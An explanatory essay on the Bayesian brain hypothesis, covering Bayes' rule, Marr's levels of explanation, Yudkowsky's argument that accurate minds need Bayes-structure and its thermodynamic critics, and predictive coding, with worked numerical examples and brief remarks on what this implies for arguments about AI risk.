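# The Bayesian brain and arguments about AI risk

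## What it means to call a brain or a machine Bayesian

The Bayesian brain hypothesis is the claim that the brain represents uncertainty and combines it with evidence approximately as Bayes' rule prescribes. Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that specifies how much evidence should change confidence in a hypothesis. Psychologists and neuroscientists have applied the idea to vision, touch, movement, language and learning. It has also entered arguments about artificial intelligence, because a theory of how well brains reason raises the question of how much better a machine could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who argues that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, holds that every accurate mind must contain Bayesian structure, but he doubts that the brain is literally a Bayesian engine. Some neuroscientists believe that it is. Much of the disagreement depends on what calling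 something "Bayesian" implies.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose someone walks into a dim kitchen, sees a round, reddish shape on the counter, and wonders whether it is an apple. She knows from experience that about one in five objects on this counter is an apple. That 20% is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Expressed as odds, it is 1 to 4.

The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Say that an apple in this light would look round and reddish 60% of the time, and that the other things on the counter (tomatoes, a ball, a mug seen end-on) would look that way 5% of the time. Dividing 60 by 5 gives a likelihood ratio of 12. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

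posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 12 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%. This is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. Counting gives the same answer. If 20 of the 100 objects on the counter are apples, 12 of those apples look round and reddish, and 4 of the other 80 objects do too, then 12 of the 16 round, reddish objects are apples. Someone who ignored the prior and used only the likelihood ratio would be overconfident, at 92%.

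In its teaching slides, the Gershman Lab, a Harvard group that studies computation in the mind, writes the rule in logarithms, so that the multiplication becomes an addition. In base 2, the kitchen example starts at −2 bits, gains about 3.6 from the glimpse and ends at about 1.6. Each new piece of evidence adds another term, provided the pieces are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. A smell of apples would count nearly in full, while a second glance from the same spot would add little. The additive form interests neuroscientists because neurons sum their inputs.

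Most perceptual questions have more than two possible answers. If the question is how far away the apple is, the prior is a curve over all distances. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each distance, then rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. *Bayesian efficient coding*, a paper on how neurons represent stimuli, describes the Bayesian brain as seeking to compute the whole posterior curve.

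To choose an action, an ideal observer needs costs and benefits as well as a posterior. Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, define an ideal observer as one that achieves statistically optimal performance on a specified task, given uncertain sensory information and prior knowledge, where costs and benefits determine what counts as best. Suppose the loss from biting into a wax apple is four times the gain from biting into a real one. An ideal observer that is 75% sure the apple is real would leave it alone, because a one-in-four chance of the larger loss outweighs the likely gain. At 85% it would bite. No system could perform better with the same input, so researchers use the ideal observer as a standard for measuring people, animals and single neurons.

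### From unconscious inference to the Bayesian brain

The idea that perception is a kind of inference goes back at least to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. He argued in the mid-nineteenth century that sensations are signs of their causes, not copies of them, and that the mind has to work out what is there by what he called "unconscious inferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* reproduces an example of his about grains of sand. A person who touches a table with two fingers and feels a grain under each supposes there are two grains. If she presses the fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may carry the same sensations, yet she supposes there is only one.

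In Bayesian terms, the position of the fingers changes the likelihoods. One grain cannot touch two fingers that are far apart, but if the fingers are pressed together, one grain between them easily explains both sensations, whereas two grains would require a coincidence. Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, calls such inferences "smart bets". The phrase also fits the optical illusions Helmholtz wanted to explain, since a bet that usually wins will sometimes lose. Helmholtz thought people learn the knowledge behind the bets, while his rival Ewald Hering held that the ability to see things laid out in space is inborn. Their disagreement continues in Bayesian work as the question of where priors come from.

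The mathematics came much later, in 1995, when Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the "Helmholtz machine". This computer program learns a generative model, which is an internal model of how hidden causes in the world produce sensory input. Perceiving then means running the model backwards, from the input to its probable cause. In a related theory, predictive coding, the brain predicts its input and passes on the errors in its predictions. Over the following decade, experimenters tested how people combine signals of differing quality. *The 'Bayesian Brain'*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, illustrates this with ventriloquism. The listener can't tell by ear exactly where the voice comes from but sees the puppet talking, and so hears the voice as the puppet's.

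Knill and Pouget (2004) drew this work together in *The Bayesian brain*. They argued that experiments on perception increasingly showed human performance to be "Bayes' optimal". From this evidence about behaviour they moved to a claim about the brain's internal workings, which they named the Bayesian coding hypothesis: the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions. They wrote that neurophysiological data on the hypothesis were "almost non-existent".

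### Three claims under one name

Fifteen years later the field still had no agreed definition. In *The Bayesian brain*, a 2019 commentary that shares its main title with their review, Rahnev compared Knill and Pouget's wording with that of the British neuroscientist Karl Friston, for whom the Bayesian brain infers the causes of its sensations from a generative model. Rahnev observed that neither wording mentions a computation with Bayes' rule.

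The vision scientist David Marr drew a distinction that helps to sort the meanings. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that one can explain any information-processing system at three levels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them as the computational level (what the system computes, and why), the algorithmic level (the representations it uses and the steps it takes) and the implementational level (the physical hardware, such as neurons). At the computational level, for example, a cash register does addition. Its algorithm may be to add digits from the right and carry, and its hardware may be gears or transistors. Two registers can give the same answer to every sum while using entirely different algorithms and hardware.

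At the computational level, calling a brain Bayesian means that its behaviour is close to the ideal observer's. A person who is Bayesian in this sense tells apples from tomatoes about as accurately as the dim light allows, however their brain does it.

The algorithmic claim is that the brain approximates Bayes' rule, with something in the brain serving as the prior, something else serving as the likelihood, and a process combining them. It has to approximate because the exact calculation quickly becomes too large. Rahnev notes that the visual system's response to a tilted bar depends on the bar's colour and size, the background, the lighting, and the observer's attention and arousal. Exact inference about the tilt has to sum over every combination of these factors, and twenty factors with only two values each make 1,048,576 combinations.

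At the level of implementation, the claim is that neurons encode probabilities. Some pattern of firing would have to vary with the odds, so that an experimenter could read from it both the verdict "apple" and the odds of 3 to 1. Knill and Pouget's coding hypothesis is a claim at this level.

None of these claims implies either of the others. A man could learn by trial and error to treat every round, reddish thing on that counter as an apple. His guesses there would be as good as the ideal observer's, though he would have no prior and no likelihood in his head. In a garage where the odds of an apple are only 1 to 12, he would still call such a thing an apple. A system that runs Bayes' rule would need only the new prior, which it would multiply by the likelihood ratio of 12 to get even odds. Conversely, a brain could apply the rule correctly to a prior that is badly wrong for its surroundings,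 and perform poorly. Neurons could also carry accurate probabilities that no later stage of processing uses.

Rahnev separates an "as if" view, on which the brain's computations can be treated as though they followed Bayes' theorem, from a "realist" view, on which the prior, the likelihood and the generative model are all physically present in the brain. He would keep the name "Bayesian brain" for the realist view, and wrote that nobody had yet produced direct evidence for it. Near-optimal behaviour is weak support, since algorithms that are not Bayesian can produce it too. *Are Brains Bayesian?*, the journalist John Horgan's Scientific American account of a conference at New York University, compares inferring a Bayesian brain from such behaviour to concluding that falcons use jet propulsion because falcons and fighter jets both fly well. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) makes the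 harsher charge that proponents switch between Marr's levels whenever they lack evidence at one of them. This does not apply to researchers who made only the computational claim and said so, though "Bayesian brain" is then an odd name for a claim that leaves open how the brain works.

### What a neural network is

The same three questions arise for machines, here meaning artificial neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes on the result. The largest networks have many billions of weights. The weights start out random, so the output is random at first.

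Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. A program feeds in an example, computes the loss, and uses calculus to find how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the loss, but they do not write the rules that the network ends up following, and they usually cannot work out those rules by inspecting the weights.

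A language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Given "She bit into the ripe red", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives "apple" a probability of 1/8 and the text continues with "apple", the loss, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, is 3 bits. At a probability of 1/4, it would be 2 bits. The average loss over many texts is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If "apple" follows such a phrase 30% of the time, a forecast of 30% gives a lower average loss than 10% or 90%. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable solutions, so the chatbot that the public uses is no longer purely a predictor of text.

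A language model that attaches probabilities to its forecasts is probabilistic, but that does not make it Bayesian in the algorithmic sense. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, whereas a full Bayesian treatment would keep a probability for every possible setting. One partial link is weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, which mathematically amounts to starting from a prior on which weights near zero are more probable. Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, argue that neural networks and Bayesian models are compatible, because the Bayesian model describes the problem and its ideal solution while the network belongs to the levels of algorithm and hardware. If they are right, scientists can ask how close a system's behaviour comes to the Bayesian ideal even if engineers built it without Bayesian code.

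### Four claims about future AI

Arguments about AI risk use the comparison between brains, machines and the Bayesian ideal to support or attack four claims.

- Machines can go far beyond human intelligence. A brain well short of the ideal leaves a machine room above it, and a brain already near the ideal leaves less. But an ideal observer is ideal for one task and one noisy input. People may come close to it when they judge distances and be nowhere near it when they prove theorems, and a machine with better sensors has a higher ceiling to begin with.
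- Machines can learn from far less data than they now use. How much evidence a learner needs depends on its prior. At prior odds of 1 to 4, one observation with a likelihood ratio of 12 is enough to reach 3 to 1; at 1 to 4,000 it takes four independent ones. Around the time of the New York University meeting in 2015, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum pointed to how much children learn from very little data, which he put down partly to prior knowledge and partly to what is built into the brain, as Scientific American recounts. Children thus show that fast learning is physically possible, but they do not show that a machine could manage it without a comparable head start.
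- AI may improve very fast. The fear is of an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems improve AI systems so effectively that capability rises very fast. If intelligence rests mainly on one compact rule, a better approximation to that rule could raise performance on everything at once. If it rests on a great mass of separately acquired knowledge, progress is more likely to come piecemeal. This argument depends on the algorithmic claim about brains, and near-ideal behaviour alone cannot settle it.
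- The goals of AI systems may be unlike ours. Bayes' rule leads from evidence to belief and has no term for what anyone wants. Two ideal observers can agree that the thing on the counter is an apple with probability 75%, after which one eats it and the other throws it at the cat. Active inference, the theory that action, like perception, minimises a measure of mismatch between a model and the world, blurs the separation, because it writes preferences as expectations about outcomes.

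## Yudkowsky's view: accurate minds obey Bayes, but the brain is not a Bayesian engine

In a Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether the Bayesian brain hypothesis impressed him. Yudkowsky replied that some of the people in the debate might be talking past each other. He likened the question of whether brains run a Bayesian algorithm to the question of whether a Carnot heat engine powers a Honda Accord, a comparison that sums up most of his position.

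### The car and the ideal engine

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest into something cold. The Carnot engine is an idealised version that wastes as little as physics allows. Its efficiency depends only on the two temperatures. It turns half the heat into work when the source is at 600 kelvin and the surroundings are at 300 kelvin, and no engine running between those temperatures can do better. A Carnot engine couldn't power a car, because it reaches full efficiency only by running infinitely slowly, but the limit still applies to real car engines.

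Yudkowsky imagines one person saying that every car is a thermodynamic process that needs fuel and gives off waste heat. A listener takes this to mean that a mechanic who saw a diagram of a Carnot engine would recognise the inside of a Honda. The listener objects that the diagram has no catalytic converter, which is true but irrelevant. Someone else opens the engine, finds the cylinders and correctly guesses that they turn heat into pressure, but is then told that the air conditioner works the opposite way.

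Yudkowsky's guess about whether the brain is literally a Bayesian engine is "Heck, no." He expects a few "excitingly Bayesian cylinders" among a lot of "weird ad-hoc seat belts and air conditioning". He adds that a brain that correctly identifies an apple must still be doing something that one can interpret in Bayesian terms, as starting from a prior that lets it learn what apples are and updating on evidence that separates apples from other things.

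Yudkowsky therefore doubts the algorithmic and implementational claims for most of the brain. He does not make the computational claim either, because a brain full of makeshift parts may perform far below the ideal observer. He claims that a brain is accurate only to the extent that something in it makes its conclusions track evidence. He calls that something Bayes-structure, and a process can have it without representing probabilities. In *Survival in a world of probable objects*, the academic psychologists Edelman and Shahbazi (2011) defend a similar view, that even models of cognition that seem non-Bayesian ultimately draw their justification from Bayesian considerations.

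Linear regression, for example, fits a line to scattered points by minimizing the squared errors, without an explicit prior. In *Beautiful Probability*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that Bayes' rule gives the same line if the errors follow a bell curve and all lines are equally probable beforehand. Regression with a penalty on large weights, the counterpart of weight decay in neural networks, also has a Bayesian derivation. People can use either method without knowing about its connection to Bayes' rule.

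### From true beliefs to Bayes-structure

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in two other essays from 2008, *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* and *Searching for Bayes-Structure*.

Yudkowsky begins from the idea that an accurate mind is correlated with its surroundings. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Suppose there is an apple on the counter on half of all evenings, and Anna is always right about whether it is there. Learning her belief then removes all the uncertainty about the apple, which is 1 bit. If she is right on 89% of evenings, learning her belief removes half a bit. If she decides by flipping a coin, it removes nothing. She is still right half the time, but mutual information is measured over all the evenings, so lucky guesses do not add to it.

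Under Liouville's theorem, any region of a closed system's phase space keeps its volume as the system evolves. Phase space is the set of all states the system could be in. For two particles it has 12 dimensions, three for the position and three for the momentum of each. In a toy world with a finite number of states, the theorem means that different starting states always lead to different end states.

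Yudkowsky uses such a toy world to explain how a refrigerator works. Body Y could be in any of four states, so it has 2 bits of entropy, which here means uncertainty about its state. Body X is in one definite state. After they interact, Y is certain to be in state 1, and X could be in any of four states. The 2 bits have moved from Y to X. The four possibilities cannot merge into one, so cooling one thing always moves the uncertainty somewhere else.

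Maxwell's demon seems to get around this. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, making one side of a gas hot and the other cold without doing any work. In Yudkowsky's version, a demon M already knows which of four states some water Y is in. If the water is in state 3, the demon's memory is in state 3 too. Each on its own has 2 bits of entropy, but the pair can be in only four combinations, not sixteen. Their joint entropy is:

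H(M,Y) = H(M) + H(Y) − I(M;Y) = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits

The demon then performs whichever operation takes the water from its known state to state 1.

| | Demon's entropy | Water's entropy | Mutual information | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| After | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The four possible starting combinations of memory and water states have led to four different final combinations, as Liouville's theorem requires, and the water is colder. Cooling the water has used up the demon's knowledge of it. The demon's memory is still in state 3, but the water is now in state 1 whatever state the memory is in.

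A demon that relied on a guess about the water's state would fail. To send the water to state 1 every time, it would have to reduce the sixteen possible combinations of its memory and the water to four. And if a demon could acquire real knowledge without doing work, it could keep turning warm water into ice and electricity forever. Yudkowsky concludes that one system cannot gain mutual information with another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. The interaction can be indirect. For example, a language model has never touched an apple, but people who have touched apples wrote some of its training text.

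*Searching for Bayes-Structure* applies this to minds. Suppose a mind starts with no mutual information about some part of its surroundings and later has 10 bits, enough to pick out one possibility from 1,024 equally likely ones. In between, Yudkowsky argues, it must have met evidence and processed at least some of it in the right direction. The word "Bayesian" is justified by a mathematical identity. An observation is evidence when some hypotheses make it more probable than others do, and mutual information is the average, over hypotheses H and observations E, of how much more probable:

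I(H;E) = average of log₂ [ P(E given H) / P(E) ]

A mind is thus correlated with the world if and only if it has received Bayesian evidence about it. The mind must then respond to that evidence in the right direction more often than not. Yudkowsky argues that any part of a mind that helps it find the truth must also have some Bayesian structure, even if that structure is visible only in the context of the processes around it.

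### How much evidence a confident belief needs

In the Horgan interview, Yudkowsky calls Bayes' theorem "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition". Anyone who holds a well-calibrated belief at 99% must have had a good enough prior and strong enough evidence. (Beliefs are well calibrated if those held at 99% turn out true 99% of the time.) His example is the Book of Mormon, which believers expect to recognise as true by a burning sensation in the heart. He sets the prior odds at a billion to one against. Reaching 99%, which is odds of 99 to 1, would take

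log₂(1,000,000,000) + log₂(99) ≈ 29.9 + 6.6 = 36.5 bits

of evidence, a likelihood ratio of about 99 billion. Suppose everyone would feel the sensation if the book were true, and one in ten of those expecting it would feel it even if the book were false. The likelihood ratio is then 10, or 3.3 bits, and the odds improve to one in 100 million. Eleven independent observations of that strength would be enough, but reports from people who all expected the same feeling are not independent.

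Yudkowsky adds that people can see the evidence falls short without making up numbers. That is true once the prior is very low, but he chose that prior himself, and Bayes' rule does not specify one. Someone who started at even odds would need only 6.6 bits of evidence.

### Is the claim trivial?

A photograph of the counter has a lot of mutual information with the counter, but the camera took it without using a prior or comparing hypotheses. So gaining mutual information evidently does not require inference. If the camera has Bayes-structure, then nearly all measuring devices seem to have it too.

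The best reply is that a photograph isn't itself a belief. The same reddish blob supports a 75% probability of "apple" on the kitchen counter from the previous section, but only 50% in the garage. Anyone who forms a well-calibrated belief from the photograph therefore has to use the base rate somehow. The camera is then one useful part of a larger process, and it is the whole process that has the Bayes-structure. This answers the objection but makes the claim very hard to refute, because a defender can always define the process broadly enough to include the missing prior.

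Bacteria raise the same worry. The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that brains work by predicting their input and correcting the errors. Sheredos (2012), in *Reductio ad bacterium*, argued that the bacterium *Synechococcus elongatus* meets Clark's criteria. It keeps a 24-hour clock in a protein called KaiC, which gains and loses phosphate groups in a fixed order over the day. The protein's current state serves as the cell's prediction of the time, and the cell prepares for photosynthesis accordingly. Photosynthesis supplies phosphate groups, so a shortage of them is a sign that the clock is wrong. The shortage speeds the clock up at one time of day, slows it down at another, and has almost no effect in between.

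The cell thus has a prediction, an error signal and a correction that depends on the direction of the error. Sheredos did not think it absurd to call this cognition, but he took the example as a warning against expecting Clark's theory to explain what is distinctive about human minds, especially consciousness. Yudkowsky's condition is looser than Clark's, so the warning applies even more strongly to his view.

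Inborn knowledge looks like a counterexample of another kind. An animal can hatch with accurate expectations about a world it has never observed. Yudkowsky's best answer is that the evidence reached its ancestors, and Lloyd (2025), in *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*, puts that answer into mathematics. An organism that harvests energy need not estimate any probabilities, but its way of harvesting will suit some probabilities better than others. Lloyd treats the ones it suits best as its implicit probabilities, q. If the true probabilities are p, the organism loses work equal to

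T × D(p‖q)

where T is the temperature in units of energy and D, the relative entropy, measures how badly q fits p. Suppose a food source is in state A 75% of the time, and an organism is built as if the figure were 50%. D is then about 0.19 bits, and at room temperature the organism loses about 0.003 electronvolts each time it feeds. A competitor built for 75% loses nothing.

The same quantity governs a population that updates by Bayes' rule, with each type's share as its prior. If half the organisms are built for state A to occur 75% of the time and half for 25%, one occurrence of A raises the first type's share from a half to three-quarters. Lloyd shows that over many rounds the growth rates in such a population match those produced by natural selection, if organisms reproduce in proportion to the work they extract. That is a strong assumption, since survival also depends on predators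 and luck. The learner in this proof is the population, and an individual cell may infer nothing.

Yudkowsky's claim has content because it rules out reliable knowledge of contingent facts without any evidence about them. But it gives no reason to prefer one theory of the brain to another, since any theory on which brains are accurate satisfies it. He accepts something close to this in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, where he writes that knowing that a form of thinking is Bayesian without knowing how leaves one with "nothing but a password" or at best a hint.

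### Does the argument need thermodynamics?

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the supposed link between information and thermodynamics is a mistake. In *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* (2026), he uses only Liouville's theorem to argue that Maxwell's demon must fail. Entropy corresponds to phase-space volume, which stays constant under the theorem, so no device can lower the total entropy. The proof also covers a demon that collects no information, such as a spring-loaded trapdoor that only fast molecules can push open. Norton argues that calling the volume "information" only adds a label. Yudkowsky relies on the same theorem and agrees that the demon fails, but he and Norton disagree about whether knowledge has anything to do with it.

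In the journal article *Too Good to Be True*, Norton (2026) separates two kinds of probability. When a gas molecule wanders throughout its chamber, the 50% chance of finding it on the left reflects that wandering. If a partition traps the molecule on one side so that it can serve as a memory, the 50% reflects only someone's ignorance of which side it is on. Norton holds that in general only the first kind corresponds to heat. Yudkowsky, by contrast, says that if someone learned the position and velocity of every molecule in a glass of hot water, the water would be colder.

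Yudkowsky's statement that gaining information takes work is also open to dispute. Suppose the demon has a blank memory, always in state 1, and copies the state of the water into it. The four possible starting combinations of water and memory lead to four different final ones, so Liouville's theorem allows the copying without any work. The demon must do work when it wipes the memory for reuse, because that would merge four states into one. Bub (2002), in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, defends this standard analysis against an earlier paper by Norton and John Earman, arguing that destroying information increases entropy but acquiring it in principle need not. The Landauer limit, the least energy a device must dissipate to erase one bit, is about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature. Yudkowsky mentions the analysis and dismisses the difference as "a matter of words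 and perspective". He is roughly right over a full cycle of learning and forgetting, but on this analysis a mind with spare memory could learn without doing the work he says it must do.

On this point Norton is closer to Yudkowsky than Bub is. He argues that random thermal motion tends to undo any molecular-scale step, including measurement. Making a step 20 times as likely to be completed as undone creates about 3k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This is more than four times the 0.69k usually associated with one bit. But the amount depends on the number of steps and their reliability, not on how much anyone learns. Norton appears to be in a minority. *Going Round in Circles* (2014), a paper on his dispute with the followers of Rolf Landauer, reports an apparent consensus among physicists that information processing and thermodynamics are connected.

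Yudkowsky's conclusion does not depend on the physics. If no chain of causes connects the counter with Anna's belief, she is as likely to believe the apple is there when it is absent as when it is present. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the mutual information is zero, which follows from probability theory alone. The energy involved is also tiny. At the Landauer limit, erasing 36.5 bits takes about 0.65 electronvolts, roughly a third of the energy of one photon of red light.

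### The cost of thinking

Yudkowsky himself points out a more serious gap. He writes in a parenthesis in the thermodynamics essay that his argument holds for the "logically omniscient", meaning a mind that already knows everything that follows from what it knows. No real mind does. Anyone who can multiply has all the evidence needed to show that 8,051 is not prime, since it is 83 times 97, yet most people would have to work it out. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, and no further observation would help, but nobody has enough computing power to find out. A mind that solves such problems gains no information about the world, in the argument's sense of information. Mathematics, programming and much of engineering consist largely of such problems.

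In *Beautiful Probability*, Yudkowsky responds to the amount of computation that exact Bayesian calculation requires by advising readers to "think laws, not tools". A law still applies when engineers can only approximate it. An approximation that takes less computation may be good enough nearly all the time, but it will not be more accurate than the exact calculation unless it draws on knowledge that the calculation left out. This is a fair defence of the Bayesian ideal as a limit on accuracy, but it does not help in choosing between two equally accurate approximations when one takes a second and the other a century.

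*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025), a critique on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, disputes even the claim that Bayes sets the limit on accuracy. It argues that a reasoner can obey the probability axioms and still be badly wrong, while some non-Bayesian methods guarantee good calibration whatever the prior. In the kitchen example, three-quarters of the round, reddish things on the counter are apples. A woman whose prior odds that an object is an apple are 1 to 4,000 correctly applies the likelihood ratio of 12 and arrives at a probability of 0.3%. Her neighbour ignores the prior and says 92%. On the loss used to train language models, where lower is better, she averages 6.3 bits per object and he averages 1.0, while someone who gave the true frequency would average 0.8.

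Yudkowsky could reply that the neighbour is in effect a Bayesian, since ignoring the prior amounts to assuming even odds, which here is much closer to the truth than 1 to 4,000. But this reply exposes a weakness in the comparison with engines. The Bayesian limit depends on a prior that the reasoner supplies, while the Carnot limit depends on two temperatures that anyone can measure. A LessWrong writer who signs as vae points out that Bayesian updating gives the best expected score according to one's own prior, which doesn't guarantee accuracy about the world. The interview's version, which requires a "good-enough prior", is safer than the claim that Bayesian reasoning can't be beaten.

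### Can the ideal guide a limited mind?

In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), AI researcher Richard Ngo questions whether studying a perfect reasoner teaches us anything about imperfect ones. His first example is Blockhead, an imaginary machine consisting of a giant lookup table that lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that could occur over the next million years. Blockhead would act like a superintelligence, but studying it would teach us nothing about thinking, because it only looks things up. Ngo makes the same complaint about Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of learning that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates by Bayes' rule. In his view, it simulates every possible universe, which is different from thinking.

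Ngo then has a character called Alice try to follow the ideal literally. An ideal Bayesian has already taken all its old evidence into account, so Alice proposes never to learn from old evidence. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, so she sets out to consider as many hypotheses about evil demons as she can. It gains nothing from making predictions in advance, so she stops making them. Each time, her Bayesian friend Bob tells her to use common sense. Ngo concludes that Bayesianism is being credited with what common sense achieves.

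One commenter on Ngo's essay points out that scientists constantly learn about real things from idealised limits, such as a gas with infinitely many particles. Another answers that each new use of a limit needs testing, since the matrix-multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are useless at practical sizes. A commenter who had worked on a company's spelling checker gives a more concrete example. He recognised that scattered pieces of old code together combined a prior with evidence, and noticed that two exponents that should have been equal were not. The discrepancy led him to a flaw in how the company tested the program, and fixing it improved performance. This is one unverified story, but it suggests that an ideal can help someone find faults in a system that already works. Ngo later conceded that he had not properly rebutted the claim that approximations work to the extent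 that they approximate the ideal.

His objection still applies to a common way of using the ideal, because a researcher can accept that all accurate thinking has Bayes-structure and still have no idea how to build something that thinks.

### What follows for machines

The argument doesn't rely on any facts about neurons, so it applies to machines as well. However intelligent an AI system is, it cannot reliably know facts about the world that its evidence leaves open. It may learn much more from the same evidence than a person would, though. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that there is a great deal of room to improve on people in this way, both in his story "That Alien Message" and by pointing to the brain's poor energy efficiency.

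Yudkowsky told Horgan that he did not expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms from neuroscience, any more than the first aeroplanes looked like birds. He did think their builders would need some general idea of how thinking works, as aircraft designers needed some idea of how wings push down air. Neural networks cast doubt on that expectation. If Yudkowsky is right, the accurate ones must contain Bayes-structure, but their makers produced it without knowing where it is.

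Yudkowsky treats the possibility of an intelligence explosion as a question of fact, not a consequence of Bayes' theorem. The question is whether each improvement an AI makes to itself lets it find a further one that is larger or smaller. If each improvement is k times the size of the last, capability rises very fast when k stays above 1 for long enough, and the process fizzles out when k is below 1. Yudkowsky says the answer depends on which algorithms and improvements are there to find. A machine could weigh evidence very well and still have a k below 1. Its goals are a separate matter, and depend on which of the many possible minds its builders happen to produce.

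## The view that the brain literally performs Bayesian inference

Yudkowsky expects only a few parts of the brain to be Bayesian. Some neuroscientists and philosophers expect far more. They hold that the brain contains a generative model of the world, that some of its physical states serve as priors and predictions, and that its circuits combine these with sensory input in a way that approximates Bayes' rule. This is a claim at Marr's algorithmic level, and most of them add a claim about neurons. Predictive coding is their best-developed account of how a brain could do this, while their boldest argument that every brain must do it comes from Friston's free energy principle.

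### Reasons for taking the idea literally

Knill and Pouget argued that a brain must represent uncertainty to use sensory information efficiently. Someone reaching for an apple should rely mostly on her eyes in daylight and more on her fingers after dark. Her brain could make this shift by using an internal quantity that varies with the quality of each signal. A memorised table of responses could produce the same behaviour, but it would need an entry for every combination of object, distance and lighting, and it would fail on combinations she had never met. If people weigh signals well even in new conditions, that is some evidence that their brains keep track of reliability, though it does not show that their brains represent whole probability distributions.

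The philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy emphasise how much correcting prediction errors might explain. In their theory, predictive processing, the brain perceives by quickly revising a guess, learns by more slowly revising the model that produces its guesses, and attends by changing how much weight it gives the errors. The theory also covers movement. The brain predicts the sensations of an outstretched arm, and the arm moves until the prediction is true.

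Hohwy applies the theory to binocular rivalry. When an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other, people mostly see the house for a while, then the face, then the house again. On his account, a blend of the two would fit the input but has a tiny prior, because houses and faces do not occupy the same place at the same time. "House" has a better prior but leaves the signals from the face unexplained. The resulting prediction errors push the brain towards "face", which leaves the house unexplained, and the cycle repeats. Other researchers explain the alternation as direct competition between the two inputs, with no predictions involved, so the theory's ability to account for rivalry is not yet a reason to prefer it.

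### Predictive coding step by step

Communications engineers developed predictive coding in the 1950s to compress signals. Neighbouring points in a picture usually have similar brightness, so a transmitter can predict each point from the last and send only the errors. A receiver that makes the same predictions can rebuild the picture.

*Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (1999) applied the idea to the brain. In Rao and Ballard's model, connections running down from higher visual areas carry predictions of the activity in lower areas, and connections running up carry only the errors. After they exposed such a network to natural images, its units came to resemble the simple cells of the visual cortex, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Some of the units that carried errors also showed endstopping, meaning they responded strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer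 line through the same spot. Edges in natural images tend to continue, so the rest of a long line predicts its middle well and leaves little error. Rao and Ballard therefore interpreted endstopped neurons in real brains as error detectors. The resemblance is striking, but testing whether neurons really signal prediction errors requires recordings from brains.

Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, reduces the algorithm to the estimation of a single quantity. A simplified version of his example needs only arithmetic. Suppose a woman is judging the width of an apple. Apples she has seen before average 3 inches across, with a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so her apples typically differ from 3 inches by about an inch.) The light reaching her eye suggests 2 inches, with a variance of 0.25, or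 an error of about half an inch. Her estimate starts at the prior mean of 3. At each step the algorithm computes two weighted errors:

prior error = (3 − estimate) / 1

sensory error = (2 − estimate) / 0.25

Dividing by the variance gives more weight to more reliable information. A one-inch mismatch with the eye's signal counts four times as much as a one-inch mismatch with the prior. The algorithm then adds the two weighted errors and changes the estimate by 0.1 times the total.

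| Estimate | Weighted prior error | Weighted sensory error | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −4 | −0.4 |
| 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| 2.3 | 0.7 | −1.2 | −0.05 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 2.2, where the estimate settles. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. The posterior mean is the average of 3 and 2, weighted by reliabilities of 1 and 4:

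(1 × 3 + 4 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 2.2

In dimmer light, with a sensory variance of 4, the estimate would settle at 2.8, much closer to the prior. In both cases, the errors remain at the end but cancel, because the pull towards the prior equals the pull towards the input.

Bogacz shows how a small circuit could perform Bayesian inference. The activity of one node represents the estimate, and two other nodes carry the weighted errors. Connection strengths store the prior mean and the variances, which change slowly over an animal's life. Each node does little more than add up its inputs. Each connection changes according to only its own strength and the activity of the nodes it joins, as real synapses probably do.

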